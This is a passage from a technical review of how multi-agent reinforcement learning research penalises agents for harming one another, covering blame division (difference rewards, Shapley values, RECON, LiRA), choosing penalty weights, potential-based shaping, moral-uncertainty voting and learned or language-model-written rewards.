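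When other agents set the penalty, B can consent to a loss by choosing not to punish A, which seems to make consent easiest to handle. But B may also stay silent because it is afraid of A, and a regulator that relies on complaints can't tell consent from fear.

### Self-defence and punishment

Suppose A grabs for B's last 2 berries. B shoves A away, and A drops one of its own berries into a river. A written list needs an exception for defence, so it also needs a way to detect who started the fight. The Craftax rule on proportional force used distance as a substitute. A flat ban on harming others leaves B unable to resist, and selfish agents can learn to exploit that, as they exploited the agents that always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

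The shove leaves B with 2 more berries than if it had done nothing, and A with 3 fewer, counting the 2 it failed to steal. If B's reward includes a share of A's welfare, B therefore defends itself only if the coefficient on that share is below 2/3. A counterfactual penalty has the same problem if the baseline is B doing nothing, because the shove still counts as a loss of 3 berries for A. If the baseline is a world in which A never attacked, A's loss is 1. To excuse B completely, the designer also has to decide that an attacker's loss of this size doesn't count.

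Agents punish one another by imposing losses, so a harm penalty can discourage punishment. If a harm penalty with a weight of 1 counted the fines of 0.3 in Tang and colleagues' pool game as harm, each punisher would lose 0.3 per fine in addition to what it normally loses by punishing. The designer can exempt punishment from the harm penalty, but agents may then use punishment to attack competitors, as the bad agents did with false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment.

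### Agents that exist only for training

In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) wanted to train teams that could survive the failure or hostility of one member. They defined a partner's power over an agent as how much the partner could lower the agent's return by changing one action. The agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times that power.

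In one of Li and Dennis's games, action X earns 3 points but lets the opponent take them all, while action Y earns a guaranteed 2. The agent prefers Y once λ exceeds 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that the agent's objective is equivalent to a game in which, with probability λ, an adversary takes over a partner for one step. One of their training methods approximates this game by sometimes replacing a partner's action with a hostile one.

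This adversary doesn't need protection, and a penalty for harming the learner would stop it from doing its job. Like the adversary, the cows in Craftax and the cat in the robot's room have no interests, but they count because they represent animals that do. The designer therefore has to ask what a simulated agent represents.

Each view can exclude the adversary from protection. A list or a ban can omit it from the protected agents, a welfare reward can give it a coefficient of 0, a counterfactual penalty can ignore its losses, and a regulator can reject its complaints. But in Li and Dennis's method, the adversary controls an ordinary partner for a single step, so an exclusion that covered the partner for the whole episode would let the learner harm a real teammate without penalty.

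### Two ways to starve B together

Once a loss counts as harm, we still have to decide which agents to penalize for it. In the berry case, A and C each take 3 of the 6 berries. B needs 2 and gets none, which is a harm of 2. In the box case, A and C each leave a box on the only path to the bush, and either box alone would block it. B again goes without the 2 berries it needs.

A common way to assess one agent's contribution is the difference reward, which compares the group's result with what it would have been without that agent. Applied to harm, it gives

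charge to A = harm with everyone present − harm without A

In the berry case, B would have been unharmed if either A or C had been absent. Each is therefore penalized 2, so the penalties total 4 for a harm of 2. In the box case, removing either A or C leaves the other's box on the path, so neither is penalized.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls an outcome a "responsibility gap" when it breaks a rule but no single agent is counterfactually responsible for it. One response is to hold the group responsible. Beckers and colleagues' definition of causation gives a similar answer in the box case, because the two boxes are a cause only together. Group responsibility identifies the agents involved but doesn't determine how large each one's penalty should be.

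### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published a way of dividing a joint result in 1953, the same year as his work on Markov games. Imagine that the agents arrive one at a time, and charge each for the harm its arrival adds. Then average the charges over every possible order of arrival. As a formula, agent i's share is

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where n is the number of agents, S is any group that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the harm that the group would cause.

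In the berry case, whoever arrives first adds no harm and whoever arrives second adds 2, so A's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. In the box case, the first arrival adds 2 and the second adds nothing, so A's share is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. C's share is also 1 in both cases, and the shares always add up to the total harm.

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic tested a larger version of the two cases. Four agents moved through a graph and earned a point at each step if at least m of them chose the lower level, but none ever did. With m = 1, any agent could have earned the point alone, so a method that blamed each agent for the improvement it could have made by itself assigned four times the loss in total. With m = 2, no agent could have earned the point alone, so the same method blamed nobody. The Shapley shares added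 up to the loss every time.

### What each division teaches

A fair division may not be the best one for training agents. Suppose C takes 3 berries in the berry case and leaves its box in the box case. In the berry case, A can save B by giving up 2 berries. In the box case, A can give up 1 point to carry its box out of the way. The table shows the charges before weighting and the penalty weight at which A changes its behaviour.

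| Who pays | Berry case: charges to A and C | A takes less if the weight is | Box case: charges to A and C | A moves its box if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays the whole harm | 2 and 2 | above 1 | 2 and 2 | never enough |
| Each pays its difference | 2 and 2 | above 1 | 0 and 0 | never enough |
| Each pays its Shapley share | 1 and 1 | above 2 | 1 and 1 | above 1 |

Penalizing every agent for the whole harm gives agent A the same incentive as penalizing it only for the difference between the whole harm and the harm that would occur without it, because A's actions don't affect the harm that would occur without it. The main advantage of using the difference is that it reduces noise. With 50 agents, a shared penalty mostly reflects what the other 49 are doing.

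Collecting 4 for a harm of 2 makes A face the full loss it could have prevented, although the total looks unfair. With Shapley shares, A's restraint saves B from a loss of 2 but spares A a penalty of only 1, so the weight has to be twice as high. If ten foragers had caused the harm and restraint by any one of them would have prevented it, each share would be a tenth and the weight would have to be ten times as high. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) addresses a similar problem. It scales penalties by a responsibility score and derives the smallest penalty that meets a chosen target.

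The Shapley value does better in the box case. When A moves its box, its penalty falls from 1 to 0, even though B still can't get past. C then faces the whole penalty of 2, so it has a reason to move its box too. Under the other two ways of dividing the penalty, neither agent gains by moving first.

Random behaviour early in training may still get the agents out of this trap, because at a weight of 1, A gains by moving its box if C leaves its own in the path less than half the time. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, defines responsibility as the risk an agent could have avoided by acting more safely. If C leaves its box in the path half the time, A raises the risk of a blocked path from 50% to 100% by leaving its own there, so A bears some responsibility even when C's box is also there.

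A written list of rules can sometimes avoid the need to divide responsibility among agents. A fixed penalty for leaving a box on the path applies to A whatever C does, and a quota of 2 berries each leaves B enough to live on. But the right quota depends on the number of foragers. If a third arrives and takes 2 berries, B starves even though nobody has broken the rule.

### Objections to the Shapley value

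Triantafyllou and colleagues show that under the Shapley value, an agent can receive more blame for choosing a better action. Suppose a storm is about to destroy the 6 berries. If A holds a net while C shakes the bush, they save all 6. If A picks by hand, it saves 1 whatever C does. C is asleep, so A should pick. But by their formula, A's blame is 0.5 if it holds the net and 2.5 if it picks. If A holds the net, C could save everything by waking up, so most of the blame falls on C. If A picks, C waking up would not help, and the two share the blame for the 5 lost berries equally.

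They also prove that no method can avoid this if it always divides exactly the total loss, treats equal contributors equally and spares agents that make no difference. For each group an agent could belong to, their alternative, average participation, calculates how much the group could have improved the result and splits that amount among the members who matter. It then averages the agent's shares over all the groups. A and C would still be penalised 1 each in the berry case, but only 1/3 each in the box case. The method can leave part of the total loss unassigned, but in return it offers a weaker guarantee that better behaviour won't increase blame.

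Another difficulty is that an agent's responsibility can rise with its ability to prevent harm. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two cars that crash at a snowy junction after neither brakes. If both had braked, one would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the other 60%, so a 12% risk of a crash was unavoidable. The method divides responsibility for the other 88 percentage points, assigning 0.64 to the car more able to stop and 0.24 to the other.

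By the same calculation, a car with no working brakes would get 0. This makes sense if the brakes failed without warning, but not if the driver neglected them. To penalise neglect, a designer would have to include maintenance decisions in the calculation.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the harm that every possible group of agents would cause. Two agents form 4 groups, counting the empty one, while 25 form more than 33 million. *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures* (Natan, Stern and Kalech) proposes an approximation for robots that deviate from a planned route.

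### RECON

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, avoid considering every group. Their algorithm, RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), is for robots that cause little or no damage alone but do cause damage together. For example, one warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a corridor is harmless, but several at once block the way for human workers. The full procedure has four steps:

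1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor, which already has a model of the side effects, calculates the penalty for all the policies together. If the penalty is within a set tolerance, the process stops.
3. RECON estimates how far each robot could have reduced the penalty, and divides it accordingly.
4. Each robot recomputes its policy using its share of the penalty, but still puts its task first.

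For the third step, RECON compares the current state with its "counterfactual neighbours", which are states that differ from it only in features that the robots can change and that matter to the side effect, such as the size of a shelf. Everything else stays fixed, including the robots' positions. For one robot, the neighbour might be a state where it carries a small shelf through the same corridor instead of a large one. RECON considers only neighbours that the robots could reach.

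The calculation first gives each robot a score

bᵢ = ½ × (R* + ε + R − Rᵢ)

where R is the actual joint penalty, Rᵢ is the lowest penalty among robot i's neighbours, R* is the highest possible joint penalty and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Robot i then pays R × bᵢ / Σbⱼ.

If R* is 2, A and C each receive a penalty of 1 in both the berry case and the box case, the same as under the Shapley value. But R* gives every robot a positive score, including one that could have changed nothing. If a bystander D is present, A and C are penalized 0.8 each in the berry case and D is penalized 0.4. In the box case, all three are penalized 2/3 each. D's Shapley share would be 0 in both cases.

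Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated domains. Underwater robots carried chemical samples that could damage coral, kitchen robots made soup near smelly bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves through corridors. The penalty grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor added little to the penalty for ten. This is a milder form of the box case. With the formula's constants set to 1, removing one of ten robots lowers the penalty by about 4%, so the ten difference charges would add up to only about 40% of the full penalty.

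With half the robots updating their policies, RECON had lower penalties in every domain than the original policies, a modified difference reward and a version of the caring coefficients of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. Another test used two real robots on a map where they couldn't avoid every side effect. The share of harmful states they encountered was about 10% with an extended RECON that learned to predict penalties in unseen situations, compared with 40% for the original policies, 39% for the difference reward and 47% for the caring coefficients.

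This is good evidence that RECON can reduce joint side effects, but weaker evidence that it divides blame better than other methods. As written, the modified difference reward compares the actual penalty with that of the worst neighbour, instead of with the penalty if the robot were absent. No comparison method gave every robot the whole penalty or used the Shapley value, although calculating the Shapley value for two robots involves only four groups.

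RECON also assumes that one robot's actions don't affect another's movements or task reward. That isn't true at the bush, where C can't eat what A has already picked. And because RECON ranks the task above side effects, A would move its box only if doing so didn't interfere with its task. A designer who wants to forbid harm would need to rank side effects above the task.

### Charging whoever can adjust most easily

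Dividing responsibility for a result among agents can also add errors. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes agents that examine different regions of a medical image before another agent writes the report. Giving every agent the same reward worked better than rewarding each for the difference its contribution made, partly because measuring that difference meant removing the contribution, which created a situation the finished system would never face. The experiment concerned credit for good reports, but a harm penalty calculated by removing an agent's contribution could have the same problem.

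Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, divide a penalty without asking who was to blame. Two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor, and only one has an urgent package. Either could give way, but it costs less if the other one does. Their method, LiRA, gives agent i the reward

rᵢ − Nλρᵢc

where rᵢ is its task reward, c is the shared cost, N is the number of agents and ρᵢ is its share of responsibility. The shares add up to 1, and λ rises when the total cost is over budget, as it does with a cap on expected violations. With equal shares, every agent pays λc, which is the whole penalty. LiRA instead runs short trial updates from a copy of the current training state, and changes the shares in the direction that raises the total task reward.

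In a simulation of three buildings that shared an electricity limit, LiRA gave two overcooled buildings shares of about 0.39 each and a third, already warm building a share of 0.22. Over three training runs, the average comfort score rose from −16,870 with equal shares to −14,510, while excess electricity use stayed almost the same and within budget. In a driving simulation, the score rose from about 50 to 64, and safety violations fell from 1.02 to 0.89 per thousand steps.

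These gains may depend on careful tuning. Cao and colleagues tried six other settings in the building simulation, and three did worse than equal shares.

Penalizing the agent that loses the least reward by adjusting is efficient, but it can spare a greedy agent. If each berry is worth more to C than to A, LiRA may put most of the penalty on A even when both took 3. Total reward also doesn't reflect who bears the losses. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random with one that harms 1,000 people from the same poor minority. The total harm is equal, but most people would judge the policies differently. LiRA's penalty shares also don't vary with the situation, so a robot that usually has no urgent package would still bear the larger share on the day it has one.

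## How the rules and penalty sizes are chosen

Besides deciding how A and C share a penalty, researchers must choose how large it should be and which harms the rule covers. Their methods range from guesswork to formulas with proofs.

### Setting the numbers by hand

The simplest method is to pick a penalty size, train the agents, watch what they do and adjust the penalty. In Craftax, for example, Singh and colleagues tried several penalty weights, and the lowest was too low.

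*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews research published before January 2024 on ethical behaviour in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The review narrowed 605 search results to 62 papers, although a caption gives 48. Researchers changed the reward function in 22 papers, more often than any other part of the learning system, and changed the policy in 8.

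Most of the papers don't say whose ethics the agent should follow. Among those that do, the designer or researcher decides in four, a human expert or demonstrator in three, and the user in two. Vishwanath and colleagues warn of "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around their developers' own moral judgments. They also found that research teams rarely shared test environments and usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics. The literature therefore gives a designer little help in choosing between two ways of setting a penalty.

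Hand-tuning is reasonable when there is one harm, one penalty size to tune and a fast simulator. But each attempt requires a training run, and the range of penalties that work can be narrow. With the faulty starvation detector described earlier, the penalty had to be between 13.3 and 20. A designer who tried 5, 10, 25 and 50 would miss that range and might conclude that penalties don't work.

### Ethical embedding

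Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, calculate the weight instead. Their method, ethical embedding, gives each agent the reward

task reward + w × (N + E)

where N is zero or negative and penalises violations of moral requirements, E is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts, and w is the weight. All agents face the same moral rules and the same w. At the bush, N could be −1 when A starves B, and E could be +1 when A brings B food from elsewhere.

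N and E are kept apart so that an agent can't make up for violations with good deeds. An agent's policy counts as ethical, given what the other agents do, only if it achieves the highest possible total of N and the highest possible total of E. An agent that starves another on Monday and feeds five strangers on Tuesday fails, because it could have achieved a higher total of N.

This protection comes from the definition, since the reward only adds N and E together. If A could feed C only with the berries B needs, no policy would have both the best N and the best E. No ethical policy would then exist, and the method's guarantee would not apply.

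An agent may have several ethical policies. At the bush, with only the starvation penalty in force, A can take 0, 2 or 4 berries without a violation. The best-ethical policy is the ethical policy that earns the most task reward, so A takes 4. If every agent's policy is best-ethical given the policies of the others, the policies form a best-ethical equilibrium. The designer must find a w for which every Nash equilibrium of the combined reward is a best-ethical equilibrium, because the agents could settle into any of them.

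### When a large enough weight exists

Some finite weight is guaranteed to be enough for a single agent, but not for several. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists if each agent has a policy that, whatever the others do, is morally best and earns the most task reward among the morally best policies. They call a set of such policies, one per agent, a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. The proof follows the single-agent argument, in which the designer sets the weight just high enough to deter the most tempting violation.

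The theorem doesn't apply to the example with two boxes on B's path. When each agent is penalized for the whole harm, A has a moral reason to move its box only if C moves its own, so A's best policy depends on what C does.

A fixed penalty for leaving a box on the path meets the condition. If N is −1 for leaving the box and the agent loses 1 point for moving it, any w above 1 is enough. The designer has to choose what to penalise before calculating w, because no value of w can correct a badly chosen rule.

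### Calculating the smallest weight

The algorithm has two stages. The first finds the best-ethical policy for each agent separately, ranking moral reward strictly above task reward. Because that policy is best whatever the other agents do, the algorithm can assign them arbitrary policies while it solves for one agent.

It then fixes everyone else at their best-ethical policies and asks how strongly one agent is tempted to leave its own. To do this, it finds every policy that would be best for that agent at some weight, and takes the two with the most moral reward. The weight at which they tie is

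w = (task reward of the runner-up − task reward of the best-ethical policy) / (moral reward of the best-ethical policy − moral reward of the runner-up)

At the bush this is (6 − 4) / (0 − (−1)) = 2. The algorithm repeats the calculation for each agent, takes the highest result and adds a small margin, say 0.01. If B's starvation scored −2 instead of −1, the weight would be 1 and the penalty would be the same size. So the relative sizes of the entries in the moral reward matter, but its overall scale doesn't.

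Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate this with two agents, L and R, that walk to their destinations and may find garbage in the way. An agent gains 20 points for arriving and loses 1 for every other step. The moral reward is −10 for pushing the garbage onto the other agent and +10 for pushing it into a bin.

| | L's task value | L's moral value | R's task value | R's moral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
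| Puts the garbage in the bin | −0.59 | 2.4 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Pushes it aside harmlessly | 0.59 | 0 | 2.27 | 0 |

L ties at 1.18 / 2.4 = 0.49 and R at 1.68 / 2.4 = 0.70, so the method sets w at 0.71. The agents then trained separately, and both learned to use the bin, which reduced their task reward by about 6%.

The runner-up policy in that table harms nobody, so the weight has to be as high as 0.71 to make the agents do good deeds. A lower weight would have been enough to stop them from throwing garbage at each other. A designer who wants non-maleficence without beneficence would need to leave E out before calculating w.

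The second stage also depends on the assumption that an agent is most tempted to misbehave when all the others are behaving well. This is plausible when a few agents can do the whole job. For example, if several people are crossing a shallow pond and a child falls in, one rescuer is enough, so each person is most tempted to walk on when somebody else is already helping.

The assumption fails when an agent gains more from breaking a rule if the other agent breaks it too. Suppose breaking a rule earns A 2 extra points if C keeps the rule and 4 if C breaks it, and the same holds for C. The algorithm checks only the case where C keeps the rule, so it sets w just above 2. Agents that start by keeping the rule will continue to keep it, but agents that both start by breaking it have no reason to stop unless w is above 4.

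The guarantee is valuable, but designers can't easily tell when it applies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave a test for their conditions to future work and note that testing for dominant equilibria in Markov games is an open problem. The calculation also requires solving the game exactly, which limits it to small games.

The smallest weight also leaves little room for error. At w = 2.01, A earns 4 by taking 4 berries and 3.99 by taking 6. If the value of a berry rises by 1%, or the detector misses one starvation in a hundred, A empties the bush. A designer who isn't sure of the detector or the value of a berry should use a larger margin than the theorem requires.

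### Five agents and a donation box

*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) gives up the guarantee to use larger environments. Earlier work on the same apple-gathering game had two agents on a 3 by 4 map. The new version has five agents on a 16 by 32 map, and each agent sees only the 9 by 9 area around it.

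An agent needs 15 apples to survive and loses 1 point at every step until it has them. Agents 3 and 5 always succeed in picking an apple, while the other three often fail and usually die. A donation box holds up to 10 apples. An agent gains 1 point of task reward for collecting an apple and loses 1 for donating one. Its moral reward is 0.7 for donating when it already has enough to survive, and −1 for taking an apple from the box without justification.

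The researchers first trained the agents with a weight of 10 on the moral reward, large enough for it to take priority, and took the resulting behaviour as the target. They then trained with a weight of 0. For each agent, they calculated the weight at which these two outcomes score equally, then took the highest of these weights and added a margin. Finally, they trained again at that weight to see whether the target behaviour returned. If it hadn't, they would have repeated the calculation with the new results.

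| Weight | Agent 3: task and moral reward | Agent 5: task and moral reward | All five survive | Box full at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −137.98 and 20.92 | −164.65 and 15.33 | 100% | 96% |
| 0 | −92.82 and −0.53 | −125.33 and −0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.6 | −124.56 and 20.93 | −138.02 and 15.95 | 100% | 95% |

The tie is at a weight of 39.32 / 15.61, or about 2.52, for agent 5 and at about 2.11 for agent 3. The researchers therefore chose a weight of 2.6, which is above both. At that weight, they counted no unethical acts in 1,000 simulations of 500 steps each.

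The count of unethical acts is less informative than it looks because it covers unjustified withdrawals but not failures to donate. Even the selfish agents had moral rewards only slightly below zero, presumably because there is little to take from a box that nobody fills. The change in survival from 0% to 100% of simulations is much stronger evidence, but it comes from one set of results per weight, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

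An illustration elsewhere in the paper contains an error. The text gives 1.59 as the weight at which two outcomes for one agent tie, and the accompanying table includes an agent trained at 1.6. But the table's values, −250.134 and 20.1 for the ethical outcome and −170.557 and 0.5257 for the selfish one, give a tie at 79.577 / 19.574, or about 4.07. The weight of 2.6 comes from separate figures for the full experiment, where the arithmetic is right apart from rounding.

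Even so, 2.6 is probably not the smallest weight that would work. The agents trained at 2.6 did as much good as those trained at 10 and kept more task reward, so the original target sacrificed task reward unnecessarily. Replacing that target in the formula with the outcome reached at 2.6 lowers the highest tie to about 1.48. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer: a donation loses the agent 1 point and earns it 0.7w, so if we ignore the time it takes, donating yields a net gain once w exceeds about 1.43. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report no training runs between 0 and 2.6 in the full experiment, which could show whether a smaller weight works.

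The exact method checks whether one agent would gain if it alone changed its behavior. The approximate formula compares a world in which everyone is selfish with one in which everyone is ethical, so the final training run has to provide that check.

The algorithm in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of one number, the weight w that multiplies the ethical rewards and penalties, though the paper describes it as automating the design of ethical environments. People still chose the reward of 0.7 for donating an apple and the penalty of −1 for taking it back without justification. The relative size of these values matters because an agent can do both in turn. With the chosen values, it gets 0.7w − w, a loss of 0.3w. If the reward for donating had been 1.2, the agent would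 have gained 0.2w each time, and a higher weight would have increased that gain.

### A minimum penalty for supervised agents

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* starts from the share of violations that a designer is willing to tolerate. A supervisor monitors the agents and raises an alarm when the pattern of events drifts towards a violation. It then fines the agents for H steps, in proportion to each one's responsibility. According to the paper's main theorem, the long-run share of steps with a violation can't exceed

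η = αH / (λH − g)

where α is the rate of false alarms, λ is the penalty weight and g is the most that misbehaving agents can gain per step. A designer who chooses η can solve this for the smallest penalty, which gives

λ = g/H + α/η

The paper gives a different formula, (g + αH) / (Hη), which doesn't follow from its own theorem. With g = 2, H = 25, α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the correct rearrangement gives 0.58 and the printed formula gives 1.3. If the theorem were right, the printed penalty would meet the target, but it would be larger than the minimum needed.

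The theorem looks doubtful because it requires only that λH exceed g, which compares the penalty over H steps with the gain from a single step. Suppose A gains 2 berries a day by emptying the bush and is penalized 0.58 a day. A is still 1.42 ahead each day and has no reason to stop. The paper's proof sketch compares the penalty and the gain over the whole period, which requires λ to exceed g. This is the familiar rule that the penalty for starving B must exceed 2.

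The role of α is also odd. The formula implies that fewer false alarms mean fewer violations, and that no false alarms mean none. But the easiest way to avoid false alarms is to use a detector that never goes off, so no agent is ever fined. A usable formula would have to include the rate at which the detector misses real violations, as the calculation for the faulty detector at the bush did.

The experiments don't support the fines either. In one set, agents requested shares of a limited resource, and a request above a fixed size was a violation. Every agent, supervised or not, already lost 0.2 points per violation. The supervisor could add fines or patch an agent's policy with code that blocks forbidden actions. The table shows the violation rate, averaged over 30 runs.

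| Number of agents | No supervisor | Fines only | Patches only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.634 |

Fines alone made no difference, and the whole improvement came from the patches. The paper still concludes that local fines are sufficient. Its results support blocking harmful actions more strongly than they support any formula for setting penalty size.

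### Potential-based shaping

The accountability paper also describes its fines as a form of potential-based shaping. This is a way of adding rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the main result about it in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, provided the potential at the end is zero. The agent can't affect where it starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

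Suppose the potential at the bush is 0 while enough berries remain for B and −3 once too few remain, with γ = 1. A loses 3 points when it empties the bush, but gets them back when the day ends and the potential returns to 0. A still earns 6 by taking everything and 4 by leaving some, so it takes everything and B starves.

The same argument applies to several agents. Each agent's total shifts by a constant regardless of what anyone does, so no agent's incentive to change policy is affected, and every Nash equilibrium remains, including the bad ones. The accountability paper notes that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies, but also argues that its fines make undesirable equilibria strictly worse. The same fine can't do both. If A never gets the 3 points back, the fine can deter A, but then it is an ordinary penalty.

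Potential-based shaping is still useful for moving a penalty closer to the action that caused it. Suppose A receives an ordinary penalty of 3 at nightfall if B has starved. Early in training, A may not connect the penalty with a berry it picked that morning. With the potential above added, A loses 3 points when it picks the berry, then gets 3 points back at nightfall, which cancels the ordinary penalty. The total is the same, but A should find it easier to learn which action caused the loss.

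### Voting among moral theories

A designer can calculate a weight only after someone has chosen the moral rule. If people disagree about the rule, the designer can combine several. PriENE did this by averaging the sanctions from three principles. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) instead gives each moral theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. The credences add up to 1 and could come from the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected.

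Ecoffet and Lehman look for voting systems in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. If an agent instead multiplied each theory's score for an action by the theory's credence and added the results, a theory scored in thousandths of a point would nearly always win because its numbers would be larger. Adding one agent's points to another's has the same problem. For theories as different as utilitarianism and duty-based ethics, there may be no correct way to convert one theory's scores to the other's scale.

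In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes for the episode. At every step, each learner uses some of its budget to vote for or against each available action. The program weights each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and carries out the action with the highest total.

The researchers tested this on versions of the trolley problem. In one, the agent can do nothing and let X people come to harm, divert the trolley towards 2 people, or push one large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so it ranks pushing highest. The duty-based theory scores doing nothing at 0, diverting at −1 and pushing at −4. Apart from small training artefacts, Nash voting never chose diverting, even when X was large and diverting looked like a sensible compromise. Each learner used its whole budget on its favourite option, so a credence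 of 51% was enough for a theory to determine every choice. In the simpler dilemma with only one decision, the number of lives at stake made no difference either.

Variance voting prevents this kind of tactical voting by calculating the votes directly. The score of an action is

Σ C × (Q − μ) / σ

where the sum covers all the theories, C is a theory's credence, Q is its estimate of how much good will follow from the action, μ is its average estimate over the available actions, and σ measures how widely its estimates typically spread. Dividing by σ removes the scale. In the experiments, this method chose the compromise when the credences were similar, and chose it more readily as X grew.

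Its weakness is that an option that isn't best under any theory can change the result. Suppose the agent only ever faces one dilemma, in which it can let a trolley harm five people or divert it towards one. With Ecoffet and Lehman's scores, the agent diverts the trolley if the utilitarian credence is above 50%. They then add a "doomsday" option, which scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the duty-based theory. It isn't the best option under either theory, but it widens the spread of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one victim and five almost disappears by comparison. The agent now diverts the trolley only if the utilitarian credence is above about 89%.

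The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any deterministic voting system that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must be a dictatorship, so a designer has to accept some flaw. Variance voting's sensitivity to irrelevant options is worrying for agents that might do harm, because real environments contain many terrible options. For example, A could also burn the bush down, and whether the programmer includes that action would affect how many berries A takes.

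Ecoffet and Lehman show that, with voting, designers can train the agent across many different credences in advance and then change the credences without retraining. However, voting requires a separate set of estimates for each theory, and training is often unstable with Nash voting. The tests had only one agent acting in a small grid, so they don't cover neighbouring agents whose designers hold different credences.

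### Learning the numbers from people

Designers can also infer the reward from what people do. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) combines records of human behaviour into one policy and gives the agent an extra reward for moves that this policy identifies as ethically relevant. Its three test scenarios involve fetching milk, driving while avoiding others, and driving to rescue people. The trained agents made positive ethical choices, such as saving people, more often than the human policies did, because the agents planned whole routes while the human data gave only local guidance.

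The ethics here come from the behavior of the people in the records. If most of them empty a berry bush whenever they find one, A will learn that this is normal. People often behave worse than they would approve of, so a designer may prefer to ask them what they think is right.

MORAL, a method that Peschl and colleagues published in 2022, learns several reward functions from the demonstrations of different experts, then learns how to weight them by asking a person to compare pairs of outcomes. It assigns a probability to each possible weighting and updates the probabilities after every answer. Vishwanath and colleagues class MORAL among the methods based on human expert values.

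A standard model of such comparisons gives the probability that a person prefers outcome X to outcome Y as 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward for X minus the reward for Y. Suppose A's reward is the number of berries it takes, minus w if B starves. A person compares a day on which A takes 4 berries and B survives with a day on which A takes 6 and B starves. The difference d is then 4 − (6 − w), or w − 2. Under this model, the person would choose the day on which B survives 73% of the time if w is 3, and 98% of the time if w is 6.

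Someone who always chooses B's survival has therefore shown that w is well above 2, but not whether it is 10 or 1,000. To find out, the program must offer harder choices, such as B's survival against 50 berries for A. Choosing comparisons whose answers are uncertain, which is called active learning, reduces the number of questions needed. Some people will refuse to name any number of berries that is worth B's life. The model then keeps raising w without settling on a value, and a prohibition would represent their view better.

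Comparisons can also mislead because people judge only what they see. A recording that ends at nightfall shows B eating its 2 berries but not the broken branch failing to fruit next year. And if half the respondents think B owns the bush and half think A may take 4 berries, an average weight may produce behaviour that neither half would accept.

### Automated search and rewards written by language models

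A designer with spare computing power can have a program try many reward functions. The program proposes a set of weights, trains agents with them, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next set. The regulator in Cheang and colleagues' paper does something similar while the agents are still learning. It adjusts the fine and measures how the players' total reward changes.

Choosing the score is then the moral choice. If the search maximises total berries eaten, B's starvation doesn't count, just as it wouldn't for a regulator with that goal, and a penalty of 0 scores as highly as a penalty of 3. If the score is the number of survivors, every penalty above 2 scores equally well, including one so large that A would stay away from the bush if there were the slightest risk of an accident.

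The computation needed for a search also grows quickly. Four penalty weights with five possible values each make 625 combinations, or 1,875 training runs if each combination is trained three times. Smarter methods skip unpromising combinations, but cutting repeat runs is risky. If a reward function produces a harmful policy in one training run out of 20, none of three runs will reveal the problem about 86% of the time. A search that keeps the highest scorer is also likely to favour reward functions whose harmful policies happened not to appear in the runs.

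Language models can write the reward function, including the detectors. In Eureka, a system introduced by Ma and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 read the code of a simulated environment, wrote reward code for a task, and revised it after receiving a summary of how training had gone. The tasks involved physical skills, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand, and people supplied the measure of success. Reward code for avoiding harm to another agent is harder to write because success is more difficult to measure.

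A language model asked to make sure that A doesn't starve B might mistakenly write code that subtracts 10 points from A at every step at which B has eaten fewer than 2 berries. B has eaten nothing when the day begins, so A loses points before it has done anything. If B usually arrives at noon, the penalty mostly reflects that late arrival. The code also penalizes A when a storm strips the bush, and it never penalizes C, even if C is there too.

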